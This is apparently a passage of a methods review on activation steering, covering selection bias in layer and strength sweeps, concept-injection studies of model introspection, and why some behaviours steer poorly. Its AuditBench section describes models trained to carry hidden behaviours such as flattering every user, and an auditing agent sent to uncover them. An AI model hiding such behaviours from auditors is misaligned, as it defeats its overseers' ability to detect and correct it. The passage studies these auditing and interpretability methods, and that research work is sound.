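A well-run sweep can still select the wrong strength if its score leaves out something that matters later. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, and gave an AI agent tools for discovering them. One tool showed the agent each model's normal answer next to a steered one. To choose the steering strength, the researchers tried nine values from 0 to 2 at layer 40 and measured how often the steered answers contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Stronger steering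 produced more evidence but less coherent text, so they chose 0.75 for a vector meant to increase honesty.

The honesty tool lowered the agent's success rate at finding the hidden behaviour to 22.3% of runs, from 35.5% for an agent with no extra tool. Steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort investigating them. The tuning score counted evidence for the true behaviour but did not penalise false confessions, so the researchers could not have detected this problem from the score.

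*AMBISTEER* (Riedler, Antonelli et al., 2026) reports a similar problem with models that answer questions about pictures. If a picture shows two men and the user asks "What is the man holding?", the model should ask which man is meant or answer for each. The researchers chose the strengths that most increased such replies on a development set of only ambiguous questions. Steering combined with a written instruction then also produced these replies to clear questions, and the models handled only 59.0% of inputs appropriately. Adding a classifier that detected ambiguity and reversed the steering when a question was clear raised this to 77.0%.

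### The luckiest of 110 settings

Suppose a researcher tries K settings and none of them has any real effect. Each measured effect is then pure error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard error σ, the probability that all K results fall below x is

P(best result < x) = Φ(x/σ)^K

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The average best result is

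average best result = σ × m_K

where m_K is the average of the largest of K standard normal draws. For σ = 3 percentage points, this gives:

| Settings tried | m_K | Average best result (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 |
| 33 | 2.08 | 6.2 |
| 110 | 2.54 | 7.6 |

A result of 7.6 points is more than 2.5 standard errors above zero. Someone who did not know about the other 109 settings would call it statistically significant. But if none of the 110 settings had any real effect, the chance that at least one would reach the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors in the hoped-for direction is 1 − 0.975¹¹⁰, or about 94%.

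The inflation grows slowly with the number of settings but in proportion to the standard error, so small samples are a bigger problem than testing many settings. When the true rate is near 50%, a standard error of 3 points requires about 280 yes-or-no answers. With only 50 answers, the standard error is about 7 points, and the best result from 110 independent settings would be inflated by 18 points on average.

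These figures are for the worst case, because neighbouring settings are not independent. A vector added at layer 20 is still in the residual stream at layer 21, and the difference-in-means vectors at the two layers are often similar. Researchers also usually test every setting on the same prompts. If those prompts happen to be easy to steer, all the results rise together, and this shared luck does not help any one setting beat the others. Suppose every pair of settings has a correlation of ρ between their errors. The average best result becomes

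average best result = σ × √(1 − ρ) × m_K

With ρ = 0.8, the 7.6 points shrink to 3.4.

The inflation also depends on the settings' true effects, and is worst when many of them are nearly tied. If all 110 settings truly raised the behaviour by 10 points, the best would appear to raise it by 17.6, assuming independent errors. But if one setting were 30 points better than the rest, it would almost always be chosen, and its measured effect would be close to its true one.

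### Testing the winner on new data

Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the setting on one set of examples and measuring its effect on another. The errors in the second set are independent of the errors that made the setting look best in the first, so on average the new measurement equals the setting's true effect, which is zero in the example above. This works only if the researchers test one setting on the second set, because testing ten and reporting the best would bias the result again.

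Donnelly and colleagues may have found an inflated effect in their first sweep, where the best of 33 settings for suppressing § reduced its frequency from 98.2% to 76.0% on 200 questions. When they ran the same layers and strength on 500 questions, the frequency was 82.8%, so the apparent effect shrank from about 22 points to 15. Sampling error could account for some of this, but we should expect a setting chosen as the best of 33 to show a smaller effect when measured again.

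The seven papers separated choosing from testing to different degrees:

| Study | Settings tried per vector | Data used to choose | Data behind the main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundia and colleagues | 110 | 50 validation examples (32 for free text) | Separate test set of the same size |
| Tallini and colleagues | 10 strengths | Validation examples | Separate test examples |
| Donnelly and colleagues | 33, then a finer sweep | StrategyQA and 195 unused chat prompts | Other benchmarks and other chat prompts |
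| Riedler and colleagues | Each candidate layer at two strengths, then a strength sweep | 300 development examples per task | 600 test examples per task |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 9 strengths | 20 questions put to 12 models | All 56 models, including those 12 |
| Subbiah and colleagues | Up to 20 | 5 questions | Same kind of questions for single styles; emails and summaries for transfer |
| Hiramatsu and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | Instructions not used to interpret or filter the vectors |

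The overlap in *AuditBench* should make steering look slightly too good. It can't explain why honesty steering did badly.

The writing-style study is harder to interpret. Subbiah and colleagues describe their single-style results as a best case, since they used the same kind of questions and the same judge for tuning. Many styles then became weaker when the model had to write emails or summaries, and they conclude that steering vectors do not transfer reliably between tasks. Some of that drop would be expected even without a change of task, because a setting that scored best out of as many as 20 on just five questions would probably have scored lower on five new questions of the same kind. The transfer test also used a different judge. Luck in tuning doesn't explain all the changes, since some styles, such as writing like a tweet, grew stronger in the new tasks. To measure the effect of the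 task alone, the researchers would need a score on new questions of the original kind.

### What a held-out test leaves open

A good result on held-out data shows that the chosen setting works on similar prompts, but not whether nearby settings work too. If exactly one of 110 settings raised a behaviour by 20 points and the other 109 did nothing, a held-out test of that one setting would correctly confirm the 20 points. A reader who saw only that test could not tell that the effect disappears at every other setting.

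Hundia and colleagues' results include a real case of this. They steered Llama-3.1-8B towards hallucination, meaning made-up information, with vectors taken from the last token before the answer. On test data, steering at one layer raised the hallucination score from 0.28 to 0.44, while steering at another raised it to 0.97. The researchers had chosen the strength at each layer on separate validation data, so both numbers are legitimate.

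How much the choice of setting matters depends on the claim. An engineer who wants a working tool needs one good setting and an honest estimate of its effect. A researcher who claims that a direction represents a concept also needs to show results at nearby settings, because a real representation should usually still work when the layer changes by one. Donnelly and colleagues' finer sweep offers some evidence of this kind. At a strength of 12%, intervening on each of three overlapping sets of layers reduced § to 53.6%, 46.6% and 57.4% of answers.

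Testing on new data also doesn't correct for comparing filtered directions with an unfiltered one. Hiramatsu and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to split difference-in-means vectors into 16 candidate directions and kept those with a clear, distinct effect. These usually steered more consistently than the original vector, even on new instructions, but the original vector hadn't been through any selection. To check how much the filter mattered, the researchers applied it to 16 randomly chosen differences between individual activations. At least one random candidate survived in seven combinations of dataset, model and layer, and the random survivors beat the original vector in five of them. The autoencoder's surviving directions beat the random survivors in six of the seven, which is a fairer comparison because both groups had been filtered.

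### Choosing the layer without a sweep

Choosing the layer before looking at any steering results would save most of the computation and remove most of the chances for a lucky result. Hundia and colleagues tested a way to do this using d′ (read "d-prime"), a measure of separation computed only from the activations used to build the steering vector.

They draw a line through the average positive activation and the average negative one, and record where each training example falls along it. The scale puts the negative average at −1 and the positive average at +1. Then

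d′ = |mean of positives − mean of negatives| / √(½ × (variance of positives + variance of negatives))

The numerator is always 2 on this scale, so d′ depends on how tightly the examples cluster around their averages. A typical spread of 0.65 gives a d′ of about 3.1. A high d′ means the positive and negative examples hardly overlap along the steering direction at that layer.

The researchers calculated d′ at all 22 layers for five behaviours in three models. They then steered only at the layer with the highest d′, or at the best of the top three, and compared the improvement with that of the best layer in the full sweep. The figures below are medians over the 15 combinations of behaviour and model:

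| Task and source of the vector | Top layer (5 runs) | Best of top three (15 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 83% | 97% |
| Free text, average over all answer tokens | 89% | 100% |
| Free text, last token before the answer | 80% | 99% |
| Free text, last token of the answer | 33% | 90% |

With three layers, the shortcut usually finds a setting about as good as the full sweep's, using 15 runs instead of 110. Testing only one layer is riskier. In Llama, the layer with the highest d′ raised hallucination only to 0.44, and even the best of the top three layers reached only 0.60, far below 0.97.

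The medians hide other failures. On multiple-choice questions, steering Gemma towards hallucination reached 76% with the top three layers and 96% with the full sweep. Small test sets also make individual comparisons unreliable. For flattery in Llama, the best layer in the sweep scored only one question out of 50 higher than the unsteered model, and the layer with the highest d′ scored two lower.

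Researchers can use d′ to choose a layer but not a strength, so Hundia and colleagues still tried five strengths at every layer they kept. For free text, they rejected any setting at which more than three of 32 answers were not fluent. But d′ does reduce the selection problem, because it is calculated without the steering scores, so a lucky result can't raise a layer's rank. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation, choosing among five strengths at one layer inflates a null result by 3.5 points on average, compared with 7.6 for the full sweep.

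## Do findings about model introspection depend on strength and layer?

Introspection in language models means a model's ability to report on its own internal states. Researchers test it by changing a model's activations and then asking the model about the change. The results depend heavily on how they make the change. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, had a model read nine sentences and pick the one whose activations they had changed. The model was right in 89.6% of trials when they made the change at layer 0 and in 37.7% when they made an equally strong change at layer 6. Random guessing would be right in 11.1% of trials.

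Even so, several groups have found models that can detect some changes to their activations, and this result is not just an artifact of the chosen strength and layer. That choice matters more for claims about how often models detect changes, which changes they can detect, and whether they do anything similar in ordinary use.

### Asking about an injected thought

The main method is concept injection, which means steering a model and asking whether it notices. Lindsey (2026) used it on Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He made a vector for each of 50 random words by recording the model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about {word}" and subtracting the average activations for other words. He then told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts into its mind, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. In injection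 trials, he added a word's vector at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the answer.

A second Claude model graded the answers. To count as a success, an answer had to be coherent, claim to detect a thought, name the right concept, and make the claim before mentioning the concept. The last condition excludes cases where the model infers what happened from its own odd output.

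Lindsey tested evenly spaced layers in each model and several injection strengths, measured as multiples of the concept vector. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best setting. The best layer was about two thirds of the way through the model, and strengths 2 and 4 worked about equally well. In 100 trials without an injection, the model never claimed to detect a thought.

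At low strengths, the model typically denied noticing anything. At high strengths, the concept took over the answer. For example, injecting "vegetables" produced "fruits and vegetables are good for me". Even stronger injections often produced garbled text. At later layers, the model sometimes noticed the injection only after it had started talking about the concept. A researcher who had tried only a weak or only a very strong injection could have reported that Opus 4.1 does not introspect.

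Luck can't explain the best score in this sweep, although the best of many scores is usually somewhat lucky. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. If the model claimed to detect a thought at that rate whatever Lindsey injected, the chance of 10 or more successes in 50 trials would be about 1 in 500,000 for a single setting and about 1 in 5,000 across a hundred settings. The 20% success rate is less certain, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. A reworded prompt, which invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, gave 18% in another 50 trials.

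### Does the injection just make "yes" more likely?

An injection could also raise the detection rate by making the model more likely to answer yes to any question. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found this in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers asked the model a yes-or-no detection question with injections at eight layers and five strengths. At layer 0 and strength 5, accuracy was 97.3% after they corrected for the model's usual preference for "no". From layer 16 onwards, it was about 50%, or chance.

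They then made the same injections before factual questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" At layer 0 and strength 5, the gap between the logits for "yes" and "no" moved towards "yes" by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on the factual ones. Across all 40 settings, the two shifts correlated at 0.999. The setting with the highest introspection score also had the largest bias towards "yes".

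Not all models behave this way. Lindsey ran a similar control on Opus 4.1 and found no increase in "yes" answers. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that injections into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on easy factual questions. On questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, the change reached 25.8 points. The largest change on an introspection question was 39.1 points.

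The bias can also vary between layers of one model. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts in two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They found little bias on simple factual questions, so they tried questions closer to the original, including whether the researcher had injected a thought into a different model. At many injection layers, Qwen answered yes to this question about as often as it did when asked about itself.

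At other layers, the model claimed injections in itself more often, but it still accepted some false suggestions. With injection at layer 30 and strength 6, it reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of coherent answers, and agreed in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It detected real injections at a higher rate than either of these. Lederman and Mahowald therefore conclude that the model detects injections at these layers, while at many others its answers may reflect a bias specific to this kind of prompt.

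A model that passes these tests may still be detecting oddness in general. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, searched over layers and strengths for the setting at which each model detected injections best, and then ran that setting again. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of some detections and very few false alarms. But both models also often reported an injected thought when the researchers had left the activations alone and merely written in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. When the researchers added a separate answer for a manipulated prompt, neither model could reliably tell the two situations apart. (The best setting for detecting an injection need not be the best one for distinguishing it from a strange prompt.)

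How damaging this is depends on the definition of introspection. For Singh and colleagues, a model introspects only if it forms a representation of its own states, so a generic alarm would not qualify. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts an alarm as introspective if an internal change causes it and it does not directly translate that change into an answer.

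### Noticing and naming have different best layers

Lindsey's success criterion combines two abilities, noticing that something was injected and identifying it. Lederman and Mahowald scored them separately. In Qwen3-235B, the detection rate ranged from 3.6% with injection at layer 80 to 53.9% at layer 30. Correct identification peaked at only 13.9%, with injection at layer 70.

When Qwen claimed to detect a thought but named the wrong concept, 74.8% of its 4,733 guesses were "apple". If the model had partial access to the content, its wrong guesses should have resembled the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald also tried stopping the injection at the end of the prompt. Detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in the middle or late layers. They infer that the model first detects a disturbance and later names the concept because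 the continuing injection makes that word more likely.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which Lindsey co-authored, found a similar split in the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. Detection peaked when thoughts were injected in the middle layers. To measure naming separately, the researchers started the model's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought", and the model completed it correctly more often as the injection moved towards the late layers. They did most of their analysis at layer 37 of 62 and strength 4, which had given the highest rate of detection and naming together. A study that measured only detection or only naming could reasonably have chosen a different layer.

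At their chosen setting, Macar and colleagues also found evidence that injection does not simply push the model towards answering "yes". They identified features in later layers that promote the answer "no" by default. These features were most active without injection and became less active as the strength grew in either the positive or the negative direction. When the researchers restored the features' normal activity during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. This pattern was much weaker in the base version of the model, which reported an injected thought in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one.

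### The same strength at two layers

Hahami and colleagues designed a better test, one that a bias towards "yes" can't help a model pass. They showed Llama-3.1-8B ten numbered sentences, injected a concept while the model processed one of them, and asked which one. With injection at layer 2 and strength 5, the model was right 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. For injections at layers 11 to 20, it did no better than chance.

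Their explanation is that an early injection leaves enough layers to carry the signal to the end of the prompt and turn it into an answer, whereas a late one does not. But the same strength was a larger push relative to the model's activations at early layers than at late ones. The vectors had length 1, so a strength of 5 meant a push of length 5 at every layer. Rubin and colleagues measured a typical activation length of 2.46 at layer 2 of the same model, so the push there was about twice as long as the activation. At layer 19, where Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured an average length of 35, the same push would be about 14% of the activation's length, and even the experiment's strongest push, 20, would be only 57%. The weaker relative push could therefore explain part of the collapse at later layers.

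Rubin and colleagues removed this problem by defining strength as a multiple of the median activation length at the injected layer. They studied OLMo 3 32B, an open model with released versions from throughout its training. In each trial, they added one vector to every word of one of nine sentences and took the model's most probable digit as its answer. Half the trials used concept vectors and half used random directions. They tested five layers and five strengths from 0.25 to 4, with 360 trials per setting for each of three random seeds.

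The researchers also trained a linear probe to identify the altered sentence from the activations at layer 24, at the position where the model gives its answer. At strength 4, the finished base model gave these results:

| Injection layer | Model's own answer | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% | 99.1% |
| 6 | 37.7% | 83.1% |
| Chance | 11.1% | 11.1% |

With injection at layer 6, the model got most answers wrong, even though the information usually reached the place where the model had to use it. With injection at layer 0, the model did almost as well as the probe. Testing only layer 6 might have suggested that the model can't report much of what its activations contain. Rubin and colleagues warn that a poor score at one injection site does not show a general inability. The reason for the gap between the layers remains unclear, because equal relative strength may not mean equal disruption.

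The main results all use layer 0 and strength 4, a setting the researchers say they chose after examining the sweep. As a partial check, they selected the best setting on two seeds and scored it on the third. They repeated this three times, and the same setting won each time for the finished model. Luck in the selection could not have created the 52-point difference between the layers. Choosing the best of 25 settings would add only about 5 points, even if the nine trials that share a set of sentences counted as one. However, the chosen setting combines the earliest layer and the greatest strength in the grid, so the check can't rule out that a stronger injection would have worked even better.

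The late choice of setting matters more for the paper's claim about training. At layer 0 and strength 4, the probe already reached 98.3% after 8.4 billion tokens of training, when the model's own answers were still at chance. Rubin and colleagues conclude that the information becomes easy to read long before the model can report it. But the finished model answers best at this setting. An earlier version might do better at a different layer or strength, and then the fixed setting would exaggerate how much the ability grew.

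The probe results also suggest that the task may not require much self-knowledge. In the released untrained version of the model, which had random weights, the probe picked the altered sentence 37.2% of the time. Some information about that sentence's location spreads through the network just because of how the network is built.

### How common is the ability?

One well-controlled setting is enough to show that a capacity exists. OLMo's 89.6% accuracy at layer 0 shows this, because the visible text did not reveal which sentence had changed and a general bias towards "yes" could not have produced the right digit. The failures at layer 6 do not undermine that result, but they make it misleading to say that the model "locates altered sentences 90% of the time" without naming the setting.

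Detection rates change with almost everything the experimenter controls. With injection at layer 37, Gemma 3 27B detected the injection 10.8% of the time at strength 2 and about 39% of the time at strength 4. Macar and colleagues suspected that training had taught the model to deny having thoughts, so they removed its refusal direction. Detection at strength 2 rose to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

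Pearson-Vogel and colleagues kept the layers and the strength fixed and changed only the prompt. After an injection, their model gave "yes" an average probability of 0.3% when the prompt contained just the question, and 39.9% when it also contained a document explaining how a model could access its earlier activations. With the document, the probability of a false alarm rose only to 0.8%. But the same document reduced Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

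The averages also depend on which answers and strengths are included. Lederman and Mahowald left out garbled and off-topic answers, so Qwen's 53.9% is a share of the usable answers only. For Llama 405B, they reported only strengths at which some layer reached a detection rate of at least 25%, so the peak of 31.7% comes only from strengths already known to work.

Zou and colleagues show how to get a fair estimate after a large search, and how narrowly such an estimate can apply. Their models had to identify which of ten words had been altered, or answer "none". The researchers first tested 1,000 common words at every layer and eight strengths, which gave 256 to 384 settings per model. The best settings were at layer 3 for Qwen3-4B and layer 0 for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, with pushes three to six times as long as the activation. They then kept these settings fixed, searched the vocabulary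 for the 300 concepts that each model located most accurately, and set aside 100 of them for a final test with new candidate words.

Qwen located 54% of injections, Llama 44% and Gemma 66%, averaged over six ways of labelling the positions. The search did not inflate these figures, because it did not use the test prompts. But the researchers point out that the figures apply to concepts that had passed the screen, and the models would probably locate ordinary concepts less often. The labels also made a large difference. Llama scored 71.6% with digits in order and 27.2% with number words in shuffled order. With shuffled digits, it reported an alteration in 26 of 30 unaltered prompts.

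Comparisons between models have a similar weakness. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) reports each model's accuracy at its best layer and strength, and concludes that introspection appears reliably at 2 to 3 billion parameters and generally improves with size. But a deeper model offers more layers to choose from, and the same coefficient can be a weak intervention in one model and a strong one in another. Some of the trend could therefore come from the layers and strengths tested.

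### Which changes can models report?

Zou and colleagues found that random directions of the same length as their concept vectors rarely led to a correct answer (0.8% of the time in Qwen, 6.7% in Llama and 0% in Gemma). They conclude that the models respond specifically to concepts. However, they had tuned the layer, strength and word list on concept vectors alone, and their models could always answer "none". OLMo had to choose a sentence, and at layer 6 it located 32.6% of random injections, compared with 42.8% of concept injections.

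*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports the broadest negative result, covering eight open models. Ferrara set activations to zero, rescaled them, added noise or replaced them, rather than injecting concepts. He then asked each model whether its computation had changed, and compared its answers with those from sham trials in which he had changed nothing. The AUROC was 0.5007. This is the probability that a randomly chosen real trial receives a higher detection score than a randomly chosen sham trial, and 0.5 is chance. Probes in two of the models recognised real interventions with 95.8% and 75% accuracy, so the information was present in those models.

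This is strong evidence about the interventions and questions Ferrara used, but weaker evidence about introspection in general. The part of the study that varied depth used interventions from layer 8 to layer 31, whereas Hahami and colleagues and Rubin and colleagues had their best results at layers 0 to 2. The yes-or-no format may also have hidden some ability to tell real trials from sham ones. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer in every trial that Ferrara could score, but its stated confidence separated the two kinds of trial with an AUROC of 0.647.

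Models can locate at least some meaningless disturbances to their activations. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) disturbed the activations for one sentence, either by adding random noise or by dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero. All eight of their models, with 8 to 36 billion parameters, could easily identify the disturbed sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Naming the type of disturbance was harder. Two Qwen models could do it without examples, and their accuracy varied with the strength of the disturbance.

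All of these disturbances are artificial, and some are very large. At OLMo's best setting, the added vector was four times as long as a typical activation. Lindsey cautions that concept injection puts a model in a situation unlike any in training or normal use, and that it is unclear how the results carry over. He also asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without first telling it that someone might inject a thought. At the best layer and strength 2, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested any awareness of the injected concept.

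## Why can some concepts be steered and others not?

The same steering method, applied in the same model at the same layer and strength, can work for one concept and fail for another. In a test of 36 behaviours, steering moved between 3% and 50% of prompts in the wrong direction, depending on the behaviour. Steering generally works better when the activations for examples with a behaviour are clearly separated from those for examples without it. A study of 50 behaviours found no such relationship, but it measured both separation and success differently. Because concepts vary so much, a method can look reliable or useless depending on which ones researchers test.

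### A score that hides reversals

Tan and colleagues proposed a measure of steerability that several later studies adopted. For each multiple-choice question they compute m, the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. They average m over the test questions at seven strengths, from λ = −1.5 to λ = 1.5 in steps of 0.5. (Their λ is the coefficient α.) Steerability is the slope of the best straight line through the seven averages:

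steerability = Σ λ·m̄(λ) / Σ λ²

where m̄(λ) is the average of m at strength λ. The formula is this short because the seven strengths add up to zero. A steerability of 2 means that each extra unit of strength widens the logit gap by 2, which multiplies the odds of the intended answer by about 7.4.

A straight line summarises some dose-response curves poorly. If steering in either direction reduces a behaviour by the same amount, the slope is zero, however large the effect.

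The averaging over questions causes a bigger problem. Suppose a vector shifts 60 prompts by +1.0 and 40 prompts by −0.5. The average shift is

(60 × 1.0 − 40 × 0.5) / 100 = +0.4

which looks like a modest success, although the vector moved 40% of the prompts the wrong way. A vector that shifted every prompt by +0.4 would get the same score. Tan and colleagues call the reversed prompts anti-steerable. (Not everyone uses the word this way. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), it refers to the roughly one quarter of prompts that hardly respond at ordinary strengths. A strength of 8 shifted almost all of them, but often made the text incoherent or irrelevant.)

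### Forty behaviours in two models

Tan and colleagues were the first to measure systematically how much steering varies from prompt to prompt. They used 40 datasets, most of them from a collection of personality and safety questions that Ethan Perez and colleagues had generated with a language model. They drew the personality datasets at random, three from each category, which kept them from favouring traits that were easy to steer. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, using 40% of each dataset to build the vector, 10% to choose the layer and 50% to test the result.

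Steerability varied widely between datasets and within each one. In several datasets, steering moved almost half the prompts the wrong way. In some of these, the prompts fell into two clusters, one that responded as intended and one that moved the opposite way. The choice of layer does not explain the failures. When the researchers repeated the layer sweep on the worst datasets, the best layer was nearly always the one they had already used.

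The format of the questions was part of the explanation. Although Tan and colleagues had shuffled the answer letters, steering worked better in some datasets when the intended answer was B, and in others when it was A. Suppose a vector shifts prompts by +1.5 when the intended answer is B and by −0.5 when it is A. If each letter is the intended answer for half of the prompts, the average shift is +0.5, half of the prompts are anti-steerable, and the vector partly controls which letter the model chooses. Correcting for a model's general bias toward one letter would not remove this effect, because steerability measures a change from the model's starting preference. Where the answers were "Yes" and "No", steering similarly depended on which of the two was intended. These two biases explained much of the variation in some datasets but little of it in others.

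The same datasets tended to be easy or hard to steer in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.769. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. However, both models received the same questions, so ambiguous or repetitive questions could have made a concept look hard to steer in both models even if it isn't.

Vectors also transferred fairly well to changed prompts. The researchers added an instruction telling the model to have the trait or to lack it, and steered with the vector from the ordinary prompt. Steerability before and after the change had a rank correlation of 0.891 in Llama and 0.694 in Qwen. The datasets therefore kept roughly the same order, but the effects shrank on average, particularly in Qwen. Transfer was somewhat better when the unsteered model already behaved similarly in the two settings, which is a drawback when the goal is to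 steer a model towards something it does not normally do.

### Do better examples help?

*Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested whether better training examples make steering more reliable by comparing seven ways of writing the training prompts. These differed in whether the prompt already contained the answer letter, included an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and began with five worked examples. The tests covered 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, at layer 13 and λ = 1, with 250 training examples and 500 test prompts for each vector.

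| Behaviours | Average shift in the logit gap | Prompts moved the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| Six most steerable | +2.12 to +3.15 | 9.5% to 22.5% |
| All 36 | Positive for all seven versions | 29% to 43% |
| Six least steerable | Negative for some versions | About half |

The ranges cover the seven versions of the training prompts, none of which was clearly the best. We would expect a figure of one half from a vector unrelated to the behaviour, since it would push about as many prompts one way as the other. The vectors for the six least steerable behaviours were therefore closer to having no consistent effect than to reliably producing the opposite behaviour.

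The seven versions often produced different vectors for the same behaviour. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Yet a behaviour that was easy to steer with one version was usually easy to steer with the others. Results for individual prompts were less consistent. Braun (2025) found that, for some pairs of versions, one tended to work on the prompts where the other didn't, in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis that extends the paper.

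Braun concludes that reliability depends mainly on how the model represents a behaviour, and that better training prompts can't fix poor reliability. The experiment only partly supports this, because all seven prompt versions reused the same questions and answers, and every test used the plain format in which the original method builds its vectors. A stronger test would use a new set of questions about the same trait.

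### What the activations predict

Braun and colleagues looked for an explanation in the activations. They measured the cosine similarity between the steering vector v and the difference each training pair contributes to it, dᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻. Steering had larger effects and moved fewer prompts the wrong way when these differences pointed in similar directions. The separation measure d′, which Hundia and colleagues used to choose a layer, also predicted both outcomes.

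This makes sense because adding v shifts every prompt in the same direction. If two pairs of examples differ along different directions, no single vector matches both.

Part of the correlation is simple arithmetic, though. Since v is the average of the differences, its length is

‖v‖ = average of (‖dᵢ‖ × cos θᵢ)

where θᵢ is the angle between dᵢ and v. Differences that disagree cancel out and leave a short vector. In the thesis, a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours, and more than four times as long for the least steerable. At λ = 1, an easy behaviour therefore got a push about half as long as a typical difference, and a hard one got less than a quarter. Some behaviours may have looked hard to steer partly because the push was weaker.

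The share of anti-steerable prompts is better evidence because it depends much less on the steering vector's length. As long as the response is roughly linear, a longer vector enlarges shifts in both the right and the wrong direction but doesn't reverse them. Behaviours with scattered differences had more anti-steerable prompts, so weak steering can't be the whole explanation.

Braun also found directions that completely separated the positive and negative examples, even for a behaviour that was hard to steer. However, Braun fitted each direction to 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each and then checked the separation on the same activations. With more dimensions than data points, some direction will separate almost any two groups, including groups with random labels. The separation therefore does not show that the model represents the behaviour clearly and that the steering vector misses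 it.

Steering can fail even when a direction really separates examples of a concept from other text. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes directions in the outputs of attention heads that separate the examples but suppress the concept when added. The effect of steering depends on how later layers respond to the change, which the separation does not measure.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) measured something closer to that response by passing the activation at an intermediate layer straight through the model's final output step and recording how often the correct next token ranked first. Billa built 24 concept families, each with two possible answers and prompts of the same form. A family's highest rate at any layer predicted its largest steering effect, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. For continents in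 Llama 8B, the rate peaked at 70%, and steering raised the probability of the target answer by 77 percentage points. For concepts related to whether a number is odd or even, the rate peaked below 5%, and steering typically raised the probability by less than one percentage point.

A concept can also be present at a layer where this kind of steering doesn't work. At layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B, a small neural network could recover the correct answer in more than 70% of cases for each of five kinds of task, including arithmetic and capital cities. The direct readout recovered none. Difference-in-means steering had little or no effect at the middle layers and worked only at later ones. Billa's measure suits one-token answers, where the readout and the outcome are closely related by design. It may be less informative about a trait such as flattery, which a model expresses over a whole paragraph.

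### The study that found no relationship

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) tested 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B and reached the opposite conclusion about separation. The behaviours included personality traits, harmful tendencies such as deception, roles such as pirate, public figures such as Marie Curie, and style features such as capital letters. Bas and Novak steered at layer 15 with coefficients from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 scored how strongly each answer showed the trait, from 0 to 100. The correlation between separation and the average trait score was −0.045, not significantly different from zero (p = 0.756).

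The two groups of researchers did not measure the same things:

| | Braun and colleagues | Bas and Novak |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | Gap between the two averages, divided by the spread of the examples | Size of the difference, not divided by the spread |
| Success | Change from the unsteered model | Average score after steering |
| Output | Choice between two answers | Free text |
| Strength | Mainly λ = 1 | Coefficients from 1 to 20 |

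Two behaviours with the same gap between group averages can have very different d′ values, because d′ divides that gap by the spread of the individual examples. Suppose the gap is 10 units for both behaviours, but the spread is 3 units for one and 20 for the other. The first has a d′ of 3.3 and little overlap between its groups, while the second has a d′ of 0.5 and groups that overlap heavily.

It is also unclear what Bas and Novak's separation measures. They describe it in one place as a difference between activations, and in another as a difference in trait scores between the positive and negative examples. The difference in trait scores would show how strongly the example texts express the trait, but it would not directly measure how the model represents it.

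Their measure of success does not subtract the unsteered score. If steering raises agreeableness from 85 to 88 and pirate speech from 2 to 60, agreeableness gets the higher final score, even though steering changed pirate speech far more. A predictor of how much steering changes a behaviour could therefore easily fail to predict its final score.

The range of strengths may also have hidden a relationship. A larger gap between the activation averages gives a longer steering vector, so the same coefficient produces a stronger push. Over a range of 1 to 20, a longer vector would help at low coefficients but ruin the text sooner as the coefficient rose, and the two effects could cancel out. Many of the steered answers were poor, with coherence averaging 49.3 out of 100, compared with about 88 when the researchers instead told the model which role to play.

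Bas and Novak's result therefore does not refute Braun's, but it suggests that a quick look at the size of the difference isn't a way to predict which traits will steer well in free text. Braun's evidence comes from multiple-choice questions given to a single model released in 2023.

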